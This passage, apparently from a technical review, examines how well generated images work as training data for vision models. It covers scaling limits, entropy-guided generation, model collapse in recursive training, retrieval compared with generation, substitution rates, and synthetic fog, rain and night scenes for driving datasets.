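On ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photos, training on 64 million generated images gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 500,000 real ones. On the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, generated images did better than real ones at every training set size available for both, and their lead grew from 4 points to 13. But the gains from adding generated images shrank on both tests, and going from 4 million to 64 million added less than 3 points on either.

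Some of the earlier growth comes from longer training. Fan and colleagues trained for 95,000 steps on a million images and 285,000 steps on 4 million. They trained for the same number of steps on real and generated sets of the same size, so comparisons across a row are fair.

Generated images did better in CLIP training. The researchers took up to 371 million captioned photos from the web and generated a new image from each caption. The next table gives the accuracy on ImageNet photos of models that were not trained on ImageNet. The model in the last column received either the real or the generated image for a caption, chosen at random each time, so it had twice as many images but no extra training steps.

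| Captions | Generated | Real | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 8 million | 29.0 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| 64 million | 48.0 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| 371 million | 55.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |

Here the power law held up to about 64 million captions. Adding generated images more than doubled accuracy with a million captions but made no difference with 371 million.

Even with the largest generated set, the model trained on generated images scored far below the one trained on real photos on some datasets. On the tiny photos of CIFAR-10, the scores were 51.9% and 93.9%. On STL-10, which has similar classes at a higher resolution, they were 95.7% and 97.0%. The generated images probably included too few small, blurry pictures, and adding more images of the same kind would not have fixed that.

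### Why returns diminish

Enlarging a generated training set can bring little improvement, partly because the images repeat one another. With bare class names as prompts and strong guidance, increasing the set from 4 million images to 64 million raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 only from 25.8% to 26.9%. *CLUE* (2025) describes a way to make a generator's output more varied, tested on a dataset of 2,700 images in three classes. Its classifiers kept improving as the generated set grew to 27,000 images, while classifiers trained on less varied images showed no clear relationship between set size and accuracy.

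The kind of variety matters too. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) describes an experiment that added one to five edited images for each real photo of an aircraft. New backgrounds helped at every ratio. New colours and textures helped a little at low ratios, but accuracy fell as their number grew.

A second reason is that the generator cannot draw some concepts correctly. If it draws the wrong animal for "night snake", a million more images will repeat the mistake. When Fan and colleagues fitted a separate exponent to each ImageNet class, they found that classes improved faster if an independent classifier could recognise the generated objects. Results for night snakes, cassette players and espresso machines were poor at first and remained poor as the set grew. For bighorn sheep and spotlights, training on generated images already worked better than training on real ones at less than a million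 images in total, and the advantage grew with the size of the set. The variety of a class's images had almost no effect on its exponent, though the researchers warn that variety is hard to measure within one class.

Small experiments may use too few images to show these effects. *Scientific Image Synthesis* reports steady gains from 43.9% to 46.1% without saturation, but its largest training set had only 1,400 images.

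The third reason is that many generated images are too easy. Once a classifier recognises a yellow school bus seen from the front, training on another such picture improves it very little.

### Generating what the classifier finds hard

Deliberate Practice, a method from Meta, addresses the problem of easy images. Difficulty filters generate a large pool and throw most of it away, whereas this method steers the generator towards difficult images from the start. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, describe the procedure:

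1. Generate a starting set from class names with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and begin training a classifier on it.
2. Test the classifier at regular intervals on real validation photos.
3. When its accuracy has stalled for several tests, generate new images that the current classifier is unsure about.
4. Add them to the training set, keep the old ones, and continue training.
5. Repeat, then finish by lowering the learning rate without adding more data.

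The method measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier gives to class y. If it is 99% sure that a bird is a gull and not a tern, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives each a probability of one half, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value for two classes. At each denoising step, the sampler moves the unfinished image xₜ in the direction

s(xₜ, y) + ω · ∇H(f(x̂₀))

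The first term is the direction the generator would normally take to reach a likely picture of class y. In the second term, x̂₀ is the generator's current estimate of the finished image and f is the classifier. The gradient ∇H points towards changes that make the classifier less confident, and ω sets how strongly the generator follows it.

The guidance matters more than when the images are added. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, adding new images in stages without guidance gave 61.6% accuracy, about the same as generating them all in advance. Adding guidance with ω at 0.05 gave 68.0% for the same number of images and training steps. Raising ω to 0.07 lowered accuracy to 66.9%, probably because some of the most confusing images no longer show the right object.

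The classifier's weak points also change during training. Early on, guidance produced school buses in odd colours, and later buses with unusual shapes or seen from unusual angles. A filter applied once at the start could not follow these changes. Guidance makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate, but filtering a large pool for a similar benefit took about five times as much computation.

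The next table compares Deliberate Practice with real photos and with the best earlier sets generated from class names. Accuracy is in percent.

| Classes | Training images | Ordinary photos | V2 | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130,000 real | 88.5 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| 100 | 6.5 million, generated in advance | 73.3 | 72.3 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 42.0 |
| 100 | 1.9 million, Deliberate Practice | 74.3 | 66.3 | 25.9 | 76.6 | 52.0 |
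| 1,000 | 1.3 million real | 82.6 | 70.9 | 29.4 | 44.6 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 64 million, generated in advance | 54 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 52.5 | 32.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 million, Deliberate Practice | 55.1 | 49.3 | 13.4 | 57.2 | 36.0 |

On 100 classes, the method needed 3.4 times fewer images than the earlier set to reach slightly higher accuracy on ordinary photos. On the full ImageNet, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report that it needed eight times fewer. But the largest run in their table used seven times fewer images, and a run with ten times fewer matched the earlier set's accuracy of 54.1%.

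Models trained with the method scored about 15 points higher than models trained on real photos on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with 100 classes, and 12.6 and 3.5 points higher, respectively, with 1,000. They remained far behind on all three sets of natural photos. Training on images generated in advance, without the method, gave 52.5% on ImageNet-R with 1,000 classes, which accounted for most of the advantage there. Template prompts scored higher still, reaching 69.3% with 64 million images.

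Fan and colleagues' caption prompts did equally well on ordinary photos with only 1.3 million images, but writing the captions requires real photos.

Deliberate Practice raises scores, but they still level off as the training set grows. In one set of runs with 100,000 training steps each, the scores with 1.3 million images were 50.2% with the method and 44.1% without it. With 13 million images, they were 51.2% and 45.6%.

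The method trains on no real photos, but it uses labelled ones to decide when to add data (5,000 for ImageNet-100 and 50,000 for ImageNet). The classifiers did about as well on other real photos, so this didn't inflate the scores. But needing labelled real photos is a serious problem when the missing condition isn't among them. If all the validation photos show clear days, the procedure adds data when progress on clear days stalls, and it can't detect that the classifier still fails in fog.

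### Training generators on generated images

Developers increasingly train image generators on generated images. They collect some from the web by accident and add others on purpose, such as the 48 million used for Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training indiscriminately on earlier models' output causes lasting damage, which they called model collapse, and that rare cases disappear first.

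Chance alone can remove rare conditions from generated training sets. Suppose 1% of street photos show fog, and each new generator learns only from 100 images made by the one before. The probability that none of the 100 shows fog is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A generator trained on such a set has no examples of fog to learn from, and neither do its successors. Larger sets slow this loss, but generators also tend to under-produce unusual images.

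The loss of variety is measurable after one round. In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) replaced part of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion images. They trained a ResNet-50 on each mixture and separately trained a new image generator. For comparison, they trained classifiers on ImageNet mixed with other real photos from the web.

| Share replaced | Classifier, generated images (%) | Classifier, other real photos (%) | New generator's precision | New generator's recall |
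|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 75.1 | 0.699 | 0.621 |
| 40% | 72.6 | 73.9 | 0.730 | 0.585 |
| 80% | 65.3 | 68.3 | 0.795 | 0.490 |

The classifier's performance dropped little until most of the photos had been replaced, and replacing them with other real photos caused much of the same loss. The new generator's recall fell steadily, however, meaning its images covered less and less of the variety in real photos. FID nevertheless improved from 14.9 to 11.0 when 40% of the photos were replaced with generated images, so a developer relying on it would have preferred the contaminated data.

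Repeated training can also change a generator's images in unintended ways. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) describes a text-to-image model repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output. The gender balance in its pictures of ten occupations shifted, although the starting captions contained no gendered words.

Keeping real images in the training set helps a lot, but researchers disagree about how much is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when each generator learns only from generated data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

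Other results suggest that even a small share of generated data can do harm. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) cites an experiment in which Stable Diffusion collapsed after repeated training on faces, with as little as 3% of the images generated. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that 0.1% generated data can be enough to stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A model can stop improving without getting worse from one round to the next, so the proof is consistent with the findings of stability. *Context Collapse* also notes that researchers use "collapse" for several kinds of failure.

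A common safeguard is to keep all the earlier data, real and generated, and add to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some researchers believe this only delays the decline. The paper proposes selecting generated images by an entropy-based rule, which improved both image quality and the generator's ability to produce new images instead of copies.

Even with fresh real data in every round, a rare category can lose its most typical members while its total still looks normal. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), Zhang, Du and Luhan trained generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories in which bags were the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The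 researchers used only 128 training images per round and deliberately disturbed some of the generated ones, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary use. But a developer who only counts the images labelled "fog" could miss the same kind of loss. Comparing those images with real foggy photos kept from before the first round would be a better check.

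## Generated images compared with retrieved or newly collected real images

A text-to-image model learns what fog, night streets and gulls look like from a collection of real web pictures. Instead of generating images, a user could search that collection for photos of the missing condition and train the vision model on them. Comparing generated images with this retrieval baseline shows how much the generator itself contributes.

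### What a generator can add to its own training data

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits that contribution. Let W be a fact about the world, such as where the engines sit on an Airbus A320. Let D be the generator's training data and G the images it produces. If the generator learned about W only through D, then

I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If nothing in the training data shows where an aircraft's engines are, the generator can't place them reliably, and even a million generated images won't show where they belong.

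The limit applies to everything that goes into the generator, not only its training images. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a CLIP text encoder that OpenAI trained on other data, and a user who knows that gulls nest on rooftops can put that fact in the prompt.

The inequality also doesn't determine how easily a vision model can learn from the information. A generator trained on photos of gulls and photos of foggy forests may be able to combine them in a picture that no search would find, because nobody has taken such a photo. Generation can also be more convenient than searching, since a search returns a limited number of photos and depends on captions that may be vague or wrong.

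Sometimes the user can't search the generator's training data. Many developers keep this data secret, and a hospital usually can't publish its scans. It could share generated scans instead, but these may still reveal something about the patients. In *SoK*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues survey attacks that exploit such leaks and the defences against them.

### Searching the generator's source

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared generated images with retrieved ones. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its training set, LAION-2B (two billion captioned web images), was public. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on either generated or retrieved images for five tasks: recognising textures, flowers, aircraft models, car models and ImageNet's classes.

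A language model wrote the prompts for the generated images. For retrieval, the researchers used either images whose captions contained the class name or images close to the class name in CLIP's feature space, whichever worked better on validation data. They kept the 30% of each set that best matched its labels according to CLIP, and removed retrieved images that nearly duplicated test images.

With equal numbers of images, retrieved photos matched or beat generated ones on every task. The gap was large on the aircraft benchmark, where the original CLIP model scored 64.9% with a new final layer fitted to its training photos. Fine-tuning CLIP on 139,000 generated images before fitting that layer raised the score to 68.7%, while fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved images raised it to 82.7%.

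It took 500,000 generated images to match the score of about 72% reached with 15,000 retrieved images, and the two models were equal only with the new final layer. Without it, the model trained on generated images scored 28.9% and the one trained on retrieved images scored 39.5%.

Aircraft was also the only task where adding more generated images kept helping. On textures, accuracy without a new final layer rose from 56.3% to 59.6% with 110,000 generated images, then fell as the set grew further. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, larger generated sets lowered this accuracy.

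The data processing inequality doesn't explain these results by itself. The CLIP model had already learned from LAION-2B before the experiment, so the retrieved photos contained little that was new to it. They presumably helped by focusing its training on relevant images. The generated images focused it in the same way, so they must have had some other flaw.

### Artifacts and wrong details

The generated aircraft had blurred edges, other artifacts, and wrong details. An A320 has one engine under each wing, but many of the generated A320s did not. To separate the artifacts from the wrong details, Geng and colleagues redrew the retrieved photos with SDEdit, which adds the generator's artifacts while keeping much of the photo's content at moderate edit strengths.

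Any amount of redrawing lowered accuracy on aircraft, so the artifacts did harm. On ImageNet, accuracy didn't fall significantly until the edit strength reached 0.5. Aircraft photos redrawn at that strength had heavy artifacts but mostly correct engines. They were still much better for training than images generated from text, so the wrong details in the text-generated images also did harm. Redrawing at 0.6 or above damaged the engines, but these images were also better for training than the text-generated ones, perhaps because they kept the original photo's composition.

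The CLIP filter did not detect the wrong details in the generated images. Some generated "flutes" that looked obviously wrong had similarity scores of 0.263 to 0.285, while a retrieved photo needed only 0.249 to be in the top 30%.

The researchers also tested whether generated images could add something that the retrieved photos lacked, by mixing increasing numbers of them into the full set of 139,000 retrieved aircraft photos. Training on the mixture worked better than using generated images alone but significantly worse than using the retrieved photos alone.

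Two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion also did worse than retrieval. The study is from 2024, and a current generator would probably place the engines correctly more often. But newer generators have often produced worse training images than Stable Diffusion 1.5 when prompted with class names, so retrieval may still work better.

### Smaller training sets and a medical exception

Burg, Wenzel and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation* (2023), which Geng and colleagues cite. Burg's team trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photos, and then doubled the training set in different ways.

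| Added images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| The same photos, lightly redrawn by Stable Diffusion | 56.3 |
| Generated from the best text prompts | 60.9 |
| Generated after the best fine-tuning on ImageNet | 61.2 |
| Retrieved from LAION | 62.6 |
| More ImageNet photos | 70.2 |

Retrieving real photos beat all ten generative methods tested, and generated images matched it only when four to five times as many were used. Retrieval needed no GPU and took about a day, while generating the images took 867 GPU-hours. Very few of the retrieved photos were copies of ImageNet photos, so copying doesn't explain the result.

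The last row shows that retrieved photos are a poor substitute for newly collected ones. More photos from ImageNet itself raised accuracy by 13 points, compared with 5.4 for retrieved photos. Web photos differ from ImageNet's in style and age, and some show the wrong subject. A search for "papillon" can return butterflies instead of dogs, just as a prompt with that word can generate them.

With all of ImageNet as the starting point, retrieval's lead shrank to 0.2 percentage points, with 79.0% accuracy for retrieved images and 78.8% for the best generated ones. The difference was also within the margin of error on Caltech-256, another collection of everyday objects.

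Retrieval works less well when the web has few suitable photos. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou, Sahak and Ba adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images and trained a ResNet on its output. Their method, Diffusion Inversion (*Training on Thin Air*, 2023), finds a prompt vector for each training image that reproduces it, then adds noise to the vector to generate variations. The ResNet did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION, but the generator had learned from real medical images that the retrieval method didn't use. The comparison therefore doesn't show that generation is better when both have the same sources.

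Generated images have also matched real ones in training models that answer questions about pictures. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes training examples designed to correct a model's mistakes on VizWiz, a dataset of photos taken by blind people. The examples worked about as well with generated images as with real VizWiz photos, and better on three benchmarks. But each example also includes text, which may account for much of the benefit.

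### How many generated images replace one real image

The substitution rate is the number of generated images needed to match the benefit of one real image. Suppose a classifier trained on 5,000 real images scores 74.2%. If adding 5,000 more real images raises the score to 83.6%, and adding 10,000 generated images instead raises it to 83.7%, the rate is about two.

Those figures are for CIFAR-10 and come from *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares Stable Diffusion with generators trained from scratch on only the classifier's own training images. The rates in the table follow from its accuracy results when the real training set doubles. "Over" means even the largest generated set tested fell short.

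| Real images at the start | Accuracy (%) | After doubling the real images (%) | Rate, generator trained on the starting images | Rate, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 33.2 | 40.8 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 1 to 2 | over 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 | 89.9 | 93.4 | 2 to 3 | over 2 |
| ImageNet-100, 6,500 | 26.1 | 43.2 | over 10 | 1 to 4 |
| ImageNet-100, 26,000 | 62.8 | 75.5 | over 5 | 1 to 4 |
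| Blood cells, 1,200 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 1 to 2 | – |
| Blood cells, 6,000 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 1 to 2 | – |

The rate varies by dataset. On ImageNet-100, whose photos are varied and detailed, a generator trained on a few thousand images produced distorted objects, and Stable Diffusion had a large advantage from its training on web images. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are small and simple, the generator trained on the dataset itself usually did better because its images were more like the real ones. Stable Diffusion couldn't generate the blood cells properly from their names.

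The rates for CIFAR-10 and blood cells make the generated images look somewhat better than they are, because classifiers with larger training sets also trained for more steps. The generated blood cells had another advantage because Wang and colleagues added equal numbers of each cell type, while the added real images kept the original imbalance.

The rate rises as the user tries to replace more real images. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to this pattern. For CIFAR-10 and a generator trained on the starting images, it is

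generated / start ≈ 0.88^(start / 5,000) × (2.53^(real / start) − 1)

where "start" is the number of real images at the start, and "real" and "generated" are the numbers of added images with equal benefit. Starting from 5,000 photos, the formula gives about 6,700 generated images as the equivalent of 5,000 more photos, 24,000 as the equivalent of 10,000, and 67,000 as the equivalent of 15,000. The rate thus grows from 1.3 to 4.5.

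This is only a rough guide, and it is too optimistic here. In the experiment, the model needed nearly 10,000 generated training images to match its score with 5,000 photos, and with 25,000 generated images it still scored a point lower than with 10,000 photos.

Adding a few real images to a generated training set can improve a classifier considerably. In a ten-class experiment, a classifier trained on 13,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3 scored 71.9%. Adding 130 real photos, 13 per class, raised the score to 77.2%, and adding 1,300 raised it to 82.8%.

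Other researchers keep the size of the training set fixed and replace real images with artificial ones. *T-SYNTH* (2025) reports that simulated breast images could replace nearly 60% of 800 patient images without lowering average performance in finding lesions. But in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), replacing real embryo images with generated ones lowered accuracy by varying amounts. Adding generated images to the real ones could raise accuracy.

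### Comparisons under a change of condition

The retrieval comparisons so far all tested models on the standard benchmarks, without deliberately changing the conditions. Geng and colleagues left robustness for later work, and Wang and colleagues measured their substitution rates on test images of the same kind as the training images.

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 do test on shifted data. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on their generated images and report a gain of more than 10% on ImageNet-R. In *Data Augmentation for Image Classification Using Generative AI*, Rahat (2025) kept the objects in photos, generated new backgrounds, and reported improvements over baseline models of 15.6% on ordinary test data and 23.5% on shifted data. Liu and colleagues used their shifted tests only to compare ways of selecting images from the same generated pool. These results suggest that generated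 images can help under a shift, but they don't show whether retrieved photos would have helped more.

The most direct evidence comes from the tests by Yuan and colleagues described earlier. Images generated from text did much better than retrieved images on DomainNet and slightly better on PACS and NICO++, but worse on OfficeHome. So retrieval's advantage on ordinary photos doesn't carry over reliably to new conditions, possibly because a generator can draw almost any object in a named style, while a search may find few sketches of a rare object.

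Substitution rates also vary widely under a shift. The scaling results of Fan and colleagues imply a rate of more than 100 for the ordinary photos of ImageNet-V2, but only about one half for the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. However, the real training images were ordinary ImageNet photos, and real sketches and cartoons would have been harder for the generated images to match.

A user has to specify which real images a substitution rate refers to. A generated night scene may help a driving model more than several additional daytime photos would, but only a fraction as much as one labelled night photo. Where real photos of the target condition exist, as they do for bad weather on roads, they give a practical upper limit for the comparison.

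Detectors trained on artificial images can be particularly sensitive to changes in resolution. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) reports tests on real images taken at different flight altitudes. As altitude increased and each pixel covered more ground, detection accuracy fell from 51.8 to 10.5 for detectors trained only on images rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program. It fell less, from 54.7 to 33.7, for those trained on images that a GAN had refined from real ones. The researchers think that keeping real scene content preserved the details that matter at low resolution.

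### When simulated views beat real photos

Generated images can be better training data than real photos if the real photos don't match the conditions the model will face. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify paintings in photos taken by visitors to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The museum's catalogue has clean, frontal studio photos, while visitors photograph paintings from the side, under gallery lights and sometimes through glass.

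The researchers placed the catalogue pictures of 4,898 paintings on the walls of virtual galleries and rendered each from five angles in Blender. These images are simulated, so they are not evidence about image generators. The renders use the catalogue pictures unaltered, whereas a text-to-image model might have changed the brushwork or composition that identifies a painting.

A model trained on 12,403 simulated views scored 73.47 on a measure that combines correct identification with well-placed confidence, while one trained on the same number of studio photos scored 67.18. Of the 148 real visitor photos in the test, the first model identified 111 correctly and the second 104, a difference of only seven photos. The full benchmark has 1,003 visitor photos of the museum's works and many distracting images. On that benchmark, adding the simulated views to all 397,121 studio photos raised the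 score from 35.97 to 38.48.

Most of the gain came from the new viewpoints. With frontal views only, the score was 68.55, little better than with studio photos. The frontal set was a fifth the size of the five-viewpoint set, but size probably wasn't the main cause, because three viewpoints did almost as well as five with 40% fewer images.

The simulated views add the geometry of how a flat picture looks from the side, which the graphics program calculates instead of learning from photos. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the program is a second source of information. The views contain no more information about the painting itself than its catalogue picture does.

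Degrading the training images with compression, sensor noise, lower resolution and motion blur to imitate phone cameras lowered the score by 3.8 points, even though real visitor photos have these faults. Bartkowiak and colleagues suggest that the degradation hid the fine details needed to tell paintings apart.

The real training set contained no visitor photos, because collecting them for every painting is impractical. So the experiment shows that simulated views of the target condition can be more useful for training than real photos of a different one. It doesn't measure how many visitor photos the simulated views could replace.

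## Driving scenes turned into fog, rain, snow and night

Researchers have labelled real photos of roads in bad weather, so they can compare the benefit of generated fog or night photos with that of real ones. Most methods start from a labelled, clear daytime scene and change only its weather or light, so the labels stay valid as long as nothing in the scene moves.

### Translation without matched pairs

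Nobody can photograph the same traffic in both sunshine and a snowstorm, so an image translator usually has to learn from two unmatched sets, such as day photos of some streets and night photos of others. For several years the standard method was CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu, Taesung Park and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains two generators together, one to turn day photos into night photos and the other to do the reverse. A discriminator for each direction learns to distinguish the results from real photos.

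The discriminators alone would accept any convincing night scene, even one of a different street. CycleGAN therefore adds a penalty when a photo doesn't survive the round trip:

cycle loss = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a day photo, y is a night photo, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. If G deletes a parked car, F can't put it back in the right place, and the loss rises. But G can delete the car and still keep the loss low by storing the car's details in a pattern too faint for people to see, which F learns to decode.

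CyCADA, by Judy Hoffman, Eric Tzeng and colleagues (2017), uses this kind of translation to make video game scenes look more like real street photos. The game provides a correct label for every pixel, and CyCADA trains the vision model on the translated images with those labels. It also trains the model to produce similar features for translated and real images. An optional semantic loss penalises translations that change the labels predicted by a network trained on the original images. This catches some changes that the cycle loss misses, but only those that the network can recognise.

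Both methods work less well when the two sets of photos differ in content. If the night photos show more oncoming traffic than the day photos, a discriminator can use that difference, and G can lower its loss by painting headlights on an empty road that is still labeled "road".

### Keeping the road in place

A simulator can provide the matched pairs that real photography can't. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to record the movements of every vehicle and pedestrian in clear weather, then replay the same scene in rain, in fog and at night. The paired images match exactly but look like they come from a video game.

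Diffusion models can instead take the layout from a map of the scene, as ControlNet does. An edge map keeps lane markings but also the outlines of shadows, which should vanish at night. A depth map loses the markings because paint is at the same distance as the asphalt under it. A segmentation map can merge a row of parked cars into one region. Three-dimensional boxes keep each vehicle separate and in the right place from every camera, but they don't specify its exact shape.

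For video, the layout also has to stay consistent from frame to frame. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA system that places lane lines, road edges, signs and vehicle boxes in a 3D model of the scene and projects them into each frame, using the camera's position and lens. A video diffusion model generates video that follows this projection. A language model rewrites the scene's description for seven conditions, including rain, snow, fog and night, and another model extends the front view to the other cameras. The labels come from the same 3D data as the projection, so they should match the video.

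### How much of the gap generated weather closed

Shapiro and colleagues compared generated weather with real weather on ACDC, the Swiss street photos described at the beginning. They used REIN, a segmentation network that adds small trainable parts to a large frozen vision model. Their baseline had already been trained on Cityscapes and on ACDC's clear-weather photos.

They then added artificial fog, rain, snow and night images from three sources. The first was ordinary filters, which change colours and brightness, blur the photo and draw raindrops or snowflakes on it. The second was CARLA scenes restyled by a diffusion model. The third was real clear-weather photos translated by DAUNIT, a GAN trained on CARLA's matched pairs.

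The table gives mIoU on ACDC's validation photos. The last two rows show how much of the gap each method closed between clear-weather training and training on real photos of all weathers.

| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, clear weather only | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| With filters | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
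| With filters and generated images | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Real, all weathers | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |
| Gap closed, filters | −8% | 23% | 65% | 15% | – | 24% |
| Gap closed, filters and generated | −6% | 9% | 62% | 16% | – | 44% |

The full mixture raised the overall score by 1.39 points, which is 44% of the 3.18 points that real photos added (the paper's text gives 42%). The night score rose by 2.67 of a possible 4.31 points, or 62%.

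The generated images contributed little to the night result, because the filters alone did slightly better. Averaged over the four bad conditions, the score was 75.3 with filters, 75.2 with the full mixture and 78.1 with real photos. The mixture's overall lead over the filters came almost entirely from clear weather, where it beat training on real photos of all weathers by 2.9 points. Shapiro and colleagues think this is because they had five times as many artificial images as real bad-weather ones. The generated images may therefore have helped as extra training data, but they brought no measurable improvement over the filters in the missing conditions.

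The overall gain was statistically significant across ten runs, though at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The target conditions also weren't completely unseen, because the method matched the colours of its generated images to 20 unlabelled photos of each kind of weather.

The researchers also trained an object detector, EVA-02, and measured its average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. It scored 32.5 with filters, 33.0 with DAUNIT trained on plain CARLA images, and 36.4 with real photos of all weathers. Training DAUNIT on CARLA images restyled by diffusion lowered the score to 32.2 or 32.3, so more realistic training pairs for the GAN didn't produce better training images for the detector.

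Detection scores don't show which weather is hardest. Trained on real photos from all weathers, the detector scored 53.0 in fog and only 32.3 in clear weather, because ACDC's clear photos contain more small and difficult objects.

### Why night is the hardest condition

Fog and rain change how daylight reaches the camera, whereas at night the light comes from many small lamps instead. To turn a day photo into a night photo, a generator has to fill in which streetlights and headlights are on, where their light falls and what it reflects from, none of which the day photo records. It also has to remove the daytime shadows and add the noise that cameras produce in low light.

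The night filter in the ACDC experiment does almost none of this. It reduces brightness and colour, shifts the picture away from blue and darkens the sky. Its good result suggests that the network mainly needed training on dark, low-contrast images, or that the generated lights weren't accurate enough to improve it further.

Real night photos also have limited value. They raised the night score only to 62.12, whereas real snow photos helped raise the snow score to 82.54. Some parts of a night photo are too dark to identify, however much training data the network has. The gap was therefore small, and the mixture closed 62% of it.

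Photos of bad weather are a poor substitute for night photos when training a detector. Shapiro and colleagues added real photos of one condition at a time to the detector's clear-weather photos. At night, the detector scored 24.5 after training with night photos and 21.5 to 21.8 with fog, rain or snow photos. In fog, however, it scored higher after training with rain (51.1) or snow photos (51.4) than with fog photos (44.6).

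The generated night images apparently lacked what made real night photos particularly useful at night. After training on the generated images, the detector scored 21.3 at night, slightly less than the 21.8 it reached after training on generated rain.

Even a perfect translation would leave a problem with the labels. A pedestrian in dark clothes at the edge of the road might be labeled in the day photo but invisible in the night version, and training on that label rewards the network for guessing that someone is there.

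### Results by task, weather and amount of real data

Ren and colleagues tested Cosmos-Drive-Dreams on several driving tasks. The next table gives percentage scores for finding lanes in 3D, measured by F1, and finding vehicles in 3D from one camera, measured by a form of average precision. The generated rows use one generated clip for each real clip in every pass through the data. The filters come from Albumentations, a standard library that can imitate rain, fog and darkness.

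| Task and real clips | Training data | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes, 2,000 | Real | 53.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Lanes, 2,000 | Real and filtered | 54.6 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Lanes, 2,000 | Real and generated | 56.6 | 50.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| Vehicles, 2,000 | Real | 29.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| Vehicles, 2,000 | Real and generated | 33.7 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
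| Vehicles, 20,000 | Real | 45.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| Vehicles, 20,000 | Real and generated | 48.9 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 47.8 |

For lanes, adding generated video improved results over real data alone by 4.8 points in both rain and fog, and by 3.4 points at night. Filters gave about half of that gain in rain and fog and a third of it at night. They are a fairer baseline than real data alone, because the models with added clips presumably trained for more steps than the real-only model.

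Generated clips helped less when there were more real ones. For vehicles in fog, they raised the score by 4.3 points with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4 points with 20,000. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 real clips, without any generated video, raised the fog score by 15.3 points.

More generated clips weren't always better. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, one vehicle score that also penalises errors in distance was 44.6 with real clips alone. It rose to 45.9 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but fell to 43.9 with equal numbers. In a six-camera experiment, equal numbers also worked less well than half as many generated clips.

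In another experiment, the researchers added 420,000 generated clips to 1,000 real ones with human-drawn boxes. They estimated that this helped about as much as increasing the real set to 9,300 clips, or roughly 50 generated clips for each additional real one. Even this rate overstates the generator's contribution, because the generated clips used road layouts and traffic from 52,000 other real recordings.

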